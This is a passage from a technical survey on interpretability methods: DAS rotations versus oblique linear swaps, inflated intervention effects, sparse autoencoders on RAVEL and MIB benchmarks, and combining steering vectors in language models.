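The angles in language models allow much more inflation. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured $\theta$ at the readout, the last activation before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. At the median angle of 79.7 degrees, the formula gives a maximum of 3.3 times the whole.

### What the training objective selects

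DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of the desired word rises, so the loss rewards a larger effect even after the trained swap matches the effect of a full swap. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional swaps at the readout of 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. With cross-entropy, the effect was significantly larger than that of the full swap in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and each model's median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the full swap.

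They then changed only the objective, training DAS from the same initial directions to minimize the squared difference between its effect and that of the whole. Its effect ended up a median of 3% from the target, so the excess depends mainly on the training objective.

Inside the network, whole-state patching at one position usually has a smaller effect than replacing the entire input, because other positions also carry information. In six small models, cross-entropy DAS still had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and position. At 4,300 of these, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, either at that position alone or together with one other position. Most of these changes were small. Holding the attention weights at their base values removed 58% of DAS's total excess over whole-state patching,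 but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching itself. Many of the trained swaps apparently worked by making later positions attend more to the patched one.

Swapping along a single direction can exceed the total effect of swapping the whole vector, even if the direction wasn't trained. With one task excluded, swapping along the difference between class averages gave 0.88 times that total effect, and swapping along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Swapping along the bisector of these two untrained directions gave 2.11 times.

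Testing on new inputs doesn't reliably reveal the problem. On held-out prompts for RAVEL's entities, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching in 223 of the 224 cases where any single direction could. IIA can also hide the problem. In 317 of the 1,103 cases at the readout, both methods gave the right answer on every test pair, so their IIA was equal even though their effects differed.

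### Why an oblique swap has no maximum

The effects of complementary parts also add up for an oblique map, since $P + (I - P) = I$ for any projection. But the limit on each part disappears. A one-dimensional oblique swap has the form $P = ua^\top$ with $a^\top u = 1$, so its effect is

$$(g^\top u)(a^\top\Delta).$$

Take the reading vector $a = \Delta/\|\Delta\|^2$ and the writing vector $u = \Delta + t\,n$, where $n$ is perpendicular to $\Delta$ and $t$ is any number. Then $a^\top u = 1$, as required, and $a^\top\Delta = 1$, so the effect is

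$$g^\top\Delta + t\,g^\top n .$$

Unless $g$ is parallel to $\Delta$, we can choose $n$ so that $g^\top n$ is positive, and the effect then grows without limit as $t$ increases. In the two-dimensional example, $a = (1, 0)$ and $u = (1, t)$ give an effect of $1 + t$, so at $t = 10$ the effect is eleven times that of the whole.

If $g$ is parallel to $\Delta$, a tilted reading vector does the same. With $g = \Delta = (1, 0)$, $a = (1, 1)$ and $u = (1 + t, -t)$, the effect is again $1 + t$. With a rotation, the effect could not exceed 1 in this case.

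The first construction sets the activation to $h_{\text{source}} + t\,n$. This copies the entire change and then adds a term, $t\,n$, that is unrelated to the source. In a real network, the log odds eventually stop growing with $t$. For example, if the model normalizes the activation before the output, they level off at a value that depends on $n$ and no longer on the source input.

Geometry limits where a rotation can move an activation. For an orthogonal projection, the copied change $P\Delta$ is perpendicular to the remaining change $\Delta - P\Delta$. By Thales' theorem, the new activation therefore lies on the sphere whose diameter joins the base and source activations. However long DAS trains, it cannot move the activation outside this sphere. The oblique swap above does so for every nonzero $t$.

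The ball also excludes some correct interventions. In the earlier example with an overlap of 0.5, the base and source activations were (0.5, 0.87) and (1, 0), so the ball is centered at (0.75, 0.43) with radius 0.5. The correct result, (1.5, 0.87), is 0.87 from the center and so lies outside the ball. In general, the correct activation lies on the sphere only if the features don't overlap or one of them doesn't change ($c\,\delta_1\delta_2 = 0$). The restriction that prevents extreme effects therefore also makes orthogonal swaps inexact when overlapping features both change.

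### Reading from one part and writing to another

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a swap can produce the expected output through a path that the network doesn't normally use. The swap combines two perpendicular directions. The activation along the first differs between base and source, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The activation along the second can change the output, but it is the same for all the inputs, so swapping along either direction alone has no effect on the output. Swapping along their bisector can change the output because it adds part of the difference along the first direction to the activation along the second.

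Their smallest example has three hidden neurons. An input $x$ gives $h = (x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3 = x$, so only the third neuron carries the signal to the output. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third neuron gives an output of 5. Swapping along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ gives the activation $(3, 2, 1)$, whose output is also 5, even though this swap leaves the third neuron unchanged.

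Among directions that mix only the first two neurons, an orthogonal swap can produce the whole effect but no more. An oblique swap with $a = (1, 0, 0)$ and $u = (1, t, 0)$ outputs $1 + 8t$, which matches the algorithm's output of 5 at $t = 0.5$ and reaches 41 at $t = 5$.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before saying whom John gave something to. The model should continue with "Mary". The variable to swap was the order of the two names. One place they tested was a feed-forward layer with 3,072 hidden neurons, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. A single matrix maps these neurons' activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations don't affect the layer's output.

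| What the swap copies | Drop in preference for the correct name | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction there | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction there | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The swap aims to make the model choose the repeated name, and a drop of 100% means that the model's average preference for the other name has disappeared. In the feed-forward layer, most of the DAS direction's effect depended on a part that can't change the layer's output on its own. Further tests supported the direction in the residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful to the model. But swapping along that direction also had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation, so a larger effect alone doesn't prove that a direction is wrong.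 Nor does an equal effect prove that a direction is right, since the misleading swap in the three-neuron network has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole activation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Inputs usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can also have an ignored part. They apply the test to the third neuron of the small network to show that it would reject even a good direction. Removing the ignored part of $(0, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and they calculate that patching along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

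That calculation uses a vector of length 0.45, but a swap requires length one. After rescaling, the output is 5, so the third neuron passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its ignored part leaves a vector that points the same way. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this case, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions exchange roles.

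Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They consider a swap that flips 4.2% of predictions a failure to find the variable, and they point out that the preference can fall by half without changing the prediction. In the original paper, Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a network often carry the same signal, so a single part that shifts the preference by almost half still matters.

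Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as a discovery about latent causal structure. That is reasonable if the question is what the network could do, but DAS is supposed to show which algorithm the network runs. Copying the whole feed-forward activation didn't move the output toward the other name, so on these inputs the network doesn't use that layer to pass on the order of the names, even though the learned direction has an effect.

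### Activations that the network never produces

An activation inside the ball can still be unrealistic. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives an example in which natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can give a point $1.41\,r$ from the center. Swapping individual coordinates between two natural activations always gives another natural activation only if the natural activations fill a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. The paper also found that three methods, including Boundless DAS, shifted the distribution of activations in practice.

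Such a shift is harmless to a claim about behavior if it has no effect on later layers, but it is a problem if it activates a previously inactive pathway. In one of the paper's examples, a network assigns an input to class A if any of three ReLU units is active. The third unit is inactive on all natural inputs of both classes. Adding the difference between the class averages to one class B input changes the answer to A, but only because the third unit switches on. The experimenter sees the expected answer but learns nothing about how the network normally recognizes class A. In a second example, the same change gives the expected answer in one context and a third, wrong class in another.

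The proposed remedy is an extra training loss that pulls the swapped activation toward the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. On a language model with seven billion parameters, a small weight on this loss brought swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, training with a version of the loss alone cut the distance between the distributions of swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the maps transferred better to classes outside the training set. According to the paper, smaller shifts reduce the risk of hidden pathways but do not eliminate it.

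This loss would penalize the large values of $t$ that make an oblique swap powerful. But if the intended variable is correlated with other features, the average also contains part of those features, as in Haufe and colleagues' patterns, so the loss may favor writing along a mixture of the intended feature and the correlated ones.

### Fitting an algorithm that the network doesn't use

Sutter and colleagues prove that if alignment maps can be any invertible function, almost any network that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for it. The theorem assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output. An unrestricted map can then, in effect, look up which inputs the swapped coordinates came from and return an activation that gives the algorithm's answer. The theorem also assumes that the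 inputs are countable and that the algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers in order.

Flexible nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on the task with two names, even in language models with random weights. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had an almost perfect IIA from the start of training. The IIA of rotations followed the model's real accuracy more closely, although it sometimes exceeded it. The learned nonlinear map failed when the training and test sets contained different names.

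Sutter and colleagues call their rotations "linear maps" and don't test oblique ones. Still, it is possible to work out where oblique maps stand.

| Alignment map | What it can read | Where it can write | First-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Linear functions of the activation | Along the reading vectors | Limited by the ball |
| Invertible linear map | Linear functions of the activation | Along any $U$ with $A^\top U = I$ | Unlimited |
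| Any invertible function | Anything that distinguishes inputs | Anywhere | Unlimited |

An oblique map can memorize labels for a limited number of inputs. If $N$ activations are linearly independent, which requires $N \le d$, some reading vector $a$ satisfies $a^\top h_i = y_i$ for any labels $y_i$, including random ones. The writing vector can then point almost anywhere, so a swap can turn random labels into large changes in the output. A rotation can also memorize labels, but its effect stays small if the labels correspond to small differences between activations. Testing on new inputs reveals this overfitting because the memorized labels don't extend to them.

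Testing on new inputs doesn't expose the error when a property is easy to read from the activations but the network doesn't use it. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a study by Konrad and others in which a model's activations can be used to read how a text frames a moral question. The framing direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction that controls the model's moral verdict, and the framing has no measurable effect on the verdict. An orthogonal swap could still shift the verdict by up to $\|g\|\,\|\Delta\|/2$, and an oblique swap could shift it by any amount, on new texts as well as old ones. A researcher who looked only at that shift would wrongly conclude that the model bases its verdict on the framing.

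Unlike nonlinear maps, linear maps can't combine the base and the source in a way that later layers don't already compute. Suppose the network's only remaining step is to answer "true" if a linear function of the activation is positive. After any linear swap, the value of that function is a number that depends only on the source plus a number that depends only on the base, $f(s) + q(b)$.

Consider again the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects both match or both don't. After a swap of the variable for the first pair, the answer should be "true" if the source's first pair and the base's second pair have the same status. Write $s_1$ and $b_1$ for inputs where the relevant pair matches, and $s_0$ and $b_0$ for inputs where it doesn't. The swap then has to satisfy

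$$f(s_1)+q(b_1) > 0, \quad f(s_0)+q(b_0) > 0, \quad f(s_1)+q(b_0) \le 0, \quad f(s_0)+q(b_1) \le 0 .$$

The first two sums add up to the same total as the last two, so the four conditions can't all hold. If the four combinations are equally common, neither a rotation nor an oblique map can exceed an IIA of 75%. A nonlinear map can compute the comparison itself. This may explain why Sutter and colleagues found that, on this task, the IIA of rotations dropped substantially in the third layer of a small network, while the IIA of nonlinear maps stayed near perfect.

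Oblique maps are therefore much more constrained than the theorem's unrestricted maps, but they can be linear and still not identify a single algorithm, as the two counting programs showed. A demanding test uses algorithms in which the same change to a variable should move the output in opposite directions depending on the base input, because an intervention that always pushes toward the same answer can't pass it.

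### Matching the network's own effect

The most direct remedy for inflated effects is to stop rewarding them. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, CDAS, proposed by Bao and others in 2026, keeps the DAS swap but trains it to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word on the source input. At the readout, each model's median effect was 0.91 to 1.06 times that of the whole.

Inside the network, CDAS worked less well. It still changed the output at 3,720 of the places where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy. This is because CDAS trains toward the output on the complete source input, even at places that contribute little to that output. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used a squared error to train toward the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, the trained effects stayed close to the patching effect. Both targets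 require base and source to differ only in the variable under study. Otherwise, the source's output is not what the algorithm predicts after the swap.

Many different oblique swaps can match the size of an effect. In the two-dimensional example, the reading vector $(1, 1)$ and the writing vector $(x, 1-x)$ give exactly the same effect as swapping the whole activation, for every $x$. With $x = -9$, the swap adds $(-9, 10)$ to the activation, although changing the input adds only $(1, 0)$. CDAS compares many word probabilities instead of one number, so it should exclude more of these solutions, but it can't exclude differences that don't affect the next word.

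Subspaces can also be chosen without looking at the output. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, learn a rotation whose subspaces place each activation close to its nearest neighbor. In five tests on GPT-2 Small, they measured how strongly the effect of swapping one piece of information was concentrated in a single subspace. The average score was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative. Their objective doesn't reward large effects, but it depends on the map being a rotation, because a general linear map could reduce every distance by shrinking the space.

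### Limiting how far a swap can stretch

Researchers could also allow oblique maps but limit their condition number $\kappa$, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector divided by the smallest. The swap can then stretch a difference by at most

$$s = \frac12\left(\kappa + \frac1\kappa\right).$$

With this limit, the largest first-order effect for one pair, relative to the whole, is

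$$\frac12\left(1 + \frac{s}{\cos\theta} + \sqrt{s^2-1}\,\tan\theta\right),$$

which reduces to the formula for rotations when $s = 1$. The limit also determines how much overlap between two features the map can correct exactly.

| Limit on $\kappa$ | Largest overlap corrected | Largest effect, $\theta = 45^\circ$ | Largest effect, $\theta = 80^\circ$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rotation) | 0 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
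| 1.7 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| 3.7 | 0.87 | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.98 | 6.5 | 28.8 |

A condition number limit of 1.7 is enough to correct an overlap of 0.5, and it raises the maximum at 80 degrees by about 60%. Looser limits quickly become ineffective at the angles found in language models. Limiting $s$ directly would be better, because stretches that cancel in the swap also affect the condition number.

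Whitening the activations in advance restricts the map differently, because whitened DAS always writes along $\Sigma_hA$ and so can't write in a direction along which the measured activations never vary. This rules out the misleading swap in the three-neuron network, where natural activations vary only along $(1, 0, 1)$. If $x$ has variance one and the researcher adds 0.01 times the identity to the covariance matrix to make it invertible, whitening lowers the largest effect any single direction can have from 2.08 to 1.01 times the whole.

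This protection depends on measuring the covariance on inputs from the task. A direction that is constant on the task may vary widely in general text, and whitening with the covariance of general text would then make it easier to write along that direction. In the two-dimensional example, if the coordinates are uncorrelated and the second has nine times the variance of the first, the maximum rises from 1.2 to 2.1. If the second has one ninth of the variance of the first, the maximum falls to 1.03. As described earlier, whitening also has the drawback of changing correlated features along with the intended one.

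Random-network controls show how much of a score the method can produce without any learned computation. An oblique map should have the same training data, number of dimensions and stretch limit on the random network as on the trained one. A high score on the random network is a clear warning, but a low score is less conclusive because a trained network may contain pathways that are inactive on the task and absent from a random network, and an oblique swap could still activate them. Whole-state patching in the trained network checks for this at each place separately, provided the base and source differ only in the variable being swapped.

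## Sparse dictionaries and representations made more orthogonal

A linear map, whether orthogonal or oblique, can separate at most $d$ feature directions. One way past this limit is to give each feature its own direction in a larger dictionary and use a nonlinear encoder to detect which features are present. Another is to change the network so that its feature directions overlap less.

### Swapping through a sparse autoencoder

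An SAE has a reading vector and a writing vector for each of its $n$ features, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. With the reading vectors as the columns of $A$ and the writing vectors as the columns of $W$, the encoder computes the feature values and the decoder rebuilds the activation:

$$z = \sigma(A^\top h + b), \qquad \hat h = Wz + b' .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a ReLU or a similar rule, such as keeping the 20 largest values and setting the rest to zero. To swap a variable, a researcher chooses a set $S$ of features that represent it, encodes both activations, replaces the base values of those features with the source values, and decodes. The result is

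$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i\in S}\big(z_i^{\text{source}} - z_i^{\text{base}}\big)\,w_i - e_{\text{base}}, \qquad e_{\text{base}} = h_{\text{base}} - \hat h_{\text{base}} .$$

The last term is the reconstruction error, which Huang and colleagues discard in RAVEL. Adding it back ensures that swapping an input with itself changes nothing, but then any part of the variable that the SAE failed to capture keeps its base value.

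An SAE's ReLU can fix some of the errors that an orthogonal swap makes when feature directions aren't orthogonal. Consider the three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If the base contains only feature 2 and the source only feature 1, each with value 1, an orthogonal swap along $u_1$ adds $1.5\,u_1$, because feature 2 contributes −0.5 to the base reading. If the SAE reads each feature along its own direction and applies a ReLU with no offset, that −0.5 becomes zero, so the swap correctly adds $u_1$.

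But if the source contains features 1 and 3, feature 3 still interferes, and the SAE copies only half of feature 1's value. The other half is in the source's reconstruction error, which the swap ignores. When at most two features are active, $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + |h_2|/\sqrt3)$ reads feature 1 exactly, but computing the absolute value requires a second layer, and a standard SAE encoder has only one.

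Such interference is also why an SAE's reading and writing vectors may differ, as in Costa and Tolooshams' untied SAEs. The writing vectors have to add up to the activation, while the reading vectors have to cancel the interference.

The researcher must also decide which features belong in $S$. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the feature values and kept the features with large weights. This is a risky way to choose features for an intervention, because the classifier's weights don't depend on the output's gradient $g$. To first order, a small increase in feature $i$ changes the output in proportion to $g^\top w_i$. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared the gradient with the classifier on four pairs of models and SAEs. When they switched off single features that had some effect, the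 gradient predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases and the classifier in 17–35%.

### SAEs and DAS on the same tasks

RAVEL scores each method on two kinds of test. Suppose a researcher swaps the continent from a sentence about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia" if the prompt asks for the continent, but should still be "French" if it asks for the language. The overall score is the average of the two success rates, so a swap that did nothing would score about 50%, failing every test of the first kind and passing every test of the second.

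In 2024, Huang and colleagues reported these scores for Llama 2 7B, each from the best layer:

| Method | Use of swaps in training | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE | None | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons | Changes the attribute | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | Changes the attribute | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | Changes the attribute, preserves the others | 60.1 | 65.6 |

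The SAE scored slightly below 50%, the score for making no intervention. Its reconstruction error and the use of a classifier to choose features may both have contributed. Multi-task DAS uses the same kind of rotation as DAS, but its loss also penalizes changes to other attributes. On new prompts, this penalty raised the score by 8.3 points, not much less than DAS's 10.5-point lead over the SAE. The training objective can therefore matter almost as much as the choice between a rotation and a sparse dictionary.

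Some pairs of attributes remained entangled under all five supervised methods, including country with language and latitude with longitude. The model itself may not separate them, or the failure could come from a constraint the methods share, since all five swap either individual neurons or orthogonal directions. A country largely determines its language, so that pair is hard for any method to separate. Latitude and longitude are only weakly correlated across cities, so they would be a better test of whether an oblique map helps.

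The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests SAEs more fairly. It selects features from publicly released SAEs with a mask trained on swaps, so the selection has the same supervision as DAS. It also trains this kind of mask on individual neurons. The table shows IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole-state patching |
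|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama 3.1 8B | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country, Llama 3.1 8B | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Answer position, Llama 3.1 8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Carry digit, Llama 3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Carry digit, Gemma 2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

The answer position comes from multiple-choice questions about an object's color. The source can differ from the base question in both the correct position and the choice letters. Swapping the position should make the model give the base question's letter at the source's position, while swapping the answer itself should make it give the source's letter, so a method can't do well on both by copying everything from the source.

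DAS performed best on most variables. The exception in the table is the carry digit in Gemma, where every method performed at about chance. Gemma splits numbers into single digits and may not have a carry variable of the proposed kind. SAE features generally did no better than neurons.

*MIB* calls DAS's lead unsurprising because DAS is the only method in the comparison that learns its directions from the swaps. The masks can only select from directions fixed beforehand. The result therefore shows that training directions for a task works better than selecting them from a general-purpose dictionary, but not that the model's variables are perpendicular or that a rotation would beat an overcomplete dictionary trained on the same swaps. The comparison between the SAE and neuron masks is stronger evidence against these SAEs, because both masks had the same supervision and the SAE offered many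 more directions.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) suggests that an SAE's training data matters a lot. For editing GPT-2's activations on a task of choosing between two names, dictionaries built with labels worked best, followed by SAEs trained on the task's sentences and then SAEs trained on general text. Task-specific SAEs whose writing vectors stayed at their random starting values did about as well as the SAEs trained on general text.

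Later results have not closed the gap. Arad and colleagues describe a 2025 competition in which both entries on causal variables extended DAS, so neither tested a better dictionary. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured a RAVEL score of 0.706 for a widely used SAE with about 65,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), SAEs trained on whitened activations from the same layer averaged 0.717 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The SAEs also differ in other ways, so this small difference is not clear evidence that whitening helps. Neither figure is comparable with the 2024 scores, which came from a different model and implementation.

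The overall RAVEL score is repeatable. Chanin reran the test with different random seeds and found that a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs exceeds the noise. For the success rate at changing the intended attribute, the threshold is 0.075. However, Chanin also cites a finding from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that baselines with random features match trained SAEs at causal editing. If a random dictionary can support swaps as well as a trained one, a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

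### Training a model to have less overlap

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, take the second approach. They first prove a bound on how much overlap can distort an intervention. Let $x$ hold the values of $n$ features, let the columns of $W$ be their directions, each of length one, and let the activation be $h = Wx$. The model in the theorem reads the values back as

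$$\hat x = W^\top h = W^\top Wx ,$$

applies a matrix $C$, and converts the result to output probabilities with a softmax function. An ideal model would apply $C$ to the true values $x$.

Now add $\delta$ to feature $j$. Before the softmax, the real and ideal models differ by $C(W^\top W - I)(x + \delta\,\epsilon_j)$, where $\epsilon_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The matrix $W^\top W - I$ contains all the overlaps. The proof separates the part of the error that was already there from the part that the intervention adds, and then uses the fact that a softmax at least halves any difference. Averaged over all features, the squared distance between the two lists of probabilities is at most

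$$\tfrac12\|C\|^2\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|(W^\top W - I)x\|^2 + \delta^2(n-1)\,\mu\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean squared overlap between two different features and $\|C\|$ is the largest factor by which $C$ stretches a vector. If $K$ randomly chosen features are active, with independent values of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expression in parentheses becomes $(n-1)\,\mu\,(K\sigma^2 + \delta^2)$. Reducing the mean squared overlap then lowers both parts of the bound in proportion.

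By the Welch bound, $(n-1)\mu$ is at least $n/d - 1$. For the 65,536 features and 2,304 dimensions in the paper's main experiment, this minimum is 27.4, and random directions give about 28.4. Training can therefore remove overlap beyond that of random directions, but it can get only slightly below that level unless it also reduces the number of features.

The theorem also assumes that the model reads each feature along its own direction, using $W^\top$. With separate reading vectors, the error depends on $A^\top W - I$, which can be small even when features overlap heavily, as in Garg and colleagues' construction. So low overlap is sufficient for a small error under this theorem, but it isn't necessary if the network can use separate reading vectors.

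Miller and colleagues first fine-tuned an existing SAE on mathematical problems, adding a penalty equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of squared inner products between writing vectors. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features at each step. They then inserted the SAE after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, froze its writing vectors, and adapted the model and the SAE's encoder to them. The later layers receive only the SAE's output, which is built from 20 active features per token, with no reconstruction error added back.

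On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four penalties tested, from zero to $10^{-4}$. The researchers then found 12 features that represent male first names. In 30 problems about a man, they switched off the feature for his name and switched on another name's feature, for a total of 3,960 combinations. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the model's answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The old name almost always disappeared in both cases, and accuracy on the problems stayed about the same.

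A repeat on Llama 3.2 1B also found that stronger penalties made the new name appear more often. But three details weaken the case that less interference caused the improvement:

- With the strongest penalty, the model used only about two thirds as many features as without one. Having fewer features also makes it easier to keep them apart.
- The intervention set the new feature to a fixed value of 200 instead of copying a value from a source input. It therefore tested writing and not reading.
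- The rest of the generated text matched the original slightly better with the strongest penalty than with none (a recall of 0.773 against 0.763), but both intermediate penalties gave a worse match than no penalty.

The choice of variable also limits what the experiment can show. The name of the man in a problem doesn't affect the arithmetic, so the swaps don't test a variable needed to compute the answer. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this.

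Even a perfect result would be weak evidence about how the original Gemma solves these problems. The adapted model has different weights, and training forced it to work through 20 features at a time from a dictionary it didn't previously use. The same feature still responds to the same name after training, but later layers may use it differently. The method produces models that are easier to intervene on, but it can't replace DAS or an oblique map for finding out which algorithm an existing model runs.

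### Combining steering vectors

Steering makes a behavior stronger or weaker by adding a vector to the activation, without changing the weights. The vector is usually the difference between average activations with and without the behavior. When researchers add several such vectors, those that overlap reinforce or cancel one another. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone in Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic tone.

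Their method constructs perpendicular axes for the subspace that all the chosen vectors span. It then turns the part of the activation inside this subspace toward a weighted sum of the vectors and leaves the rest unchanged. The vectors keep their original angles, so the method doesn't make the behaviors perpendicular to one another. For pairs of personality traits in the same model, a language model judge scored the presence of the traits at an average of 4.03 out of 10, compared with 2.50 for adding the vectors and 1.76 for no steering. For three tones at once in Qwen 2.5 7B, the method did no better than addition (5.59 against 5.62). The method also intervenes at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token, so the results don't isolate the effect of the geometry.

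Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, say that they make the vectors orthogonal, but in the terms used here their map is oblique. If the columns of $U$ are the steering vectors, the strength of each trait is

$$A^\top h, \qquad A = U(U^\top U)^{-1}.$$

This gives $A^\top U = I$. To set trait $j$ to a target strength $t$, the method adds $(t - a_j^\top h)\,u_j$. It edits along the original, overlapping vectors and corrects for the overlap only when measuring a trait's current strength. The vectors are perpendicular in the new coordinates, as for any invertible map, but not in the activation space.

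If the vectors themselves were made perpendicular, adding one of them could change both features. In the two-feature example with an overlap of 0.5, removing the part of $u_2$ that lies along $u_1$ and rescaling gives $(0, 1)$, which equals $1.15\,u_2 - 0.58\,u_1$. Adding this vector strengthens feature 2 but also weakens feature 1, whereas the oblique method adds $u_2$ and leaves feature 1 unchanged.

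Ogasawara and colleagues tested pairs of traits in Llama 2 7B Chat, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, whose steering vectors have a cosine of 0.87. They measured how strongly the model preferred answers that showed the first trait, and how much this preference varied as they changed the strength of the second. The table gives averages over the ten pairs that overlap most.

| Method | Variation caused by the second trait | Range of control, second trait low | Range of control, second trait high |
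|---|---|---|---|
| Adding both vectors | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Setting each trait in turn, reading along its own vector | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set last | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Setting both with the oblique map | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Most of the improvement over addition comes from setting a trait to a chosen strength instead of adding a fixed amount. The oblique map's distinctive benefit is that the traits can be set in either order with the same result. Without it, setting the second trait partly undoes the first. But the variation without it, averaged over the two orders, is 0.67, lower than the 0.83 with it, so canceling the overlap doesn't reduce the total influence of one trait on the other in this test. When the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B for truthfulness, toxicity and bias together, leaving out the oblique map also gave slightly higher scores on all three test sets.

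One possible reason is that the reading vectors cancel only the overlap among the chosen traits. They lie in the span of the steering vectors, so they can't tilt away from other features, as the best linear reading vector would. When two steering vectors have a cosine of 0.87, canceling their overlap also doubles the length of the reading vectors, which doubles their response to any noise in the plane of the two vectors.

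The steering vectors themselves may also be wrong. Ogasawara and colleagues tried to make a model warmer and less sycophantic at the same time. Without steering, it chose the warm answer in 61.5% of tests. Reducing sycophancy while adding warmth lowered this to 30% with simple addition and to 43% with the oblique map. Ogasawara and colleagues attribute the remaining loss partly to their examples, because many show both traits and few show warmth without sycophancy. A steering vector computed as a difference between averages then contains some of each trait, and neither making the vectors perpendicular nor using better reading vectors can separate the two.
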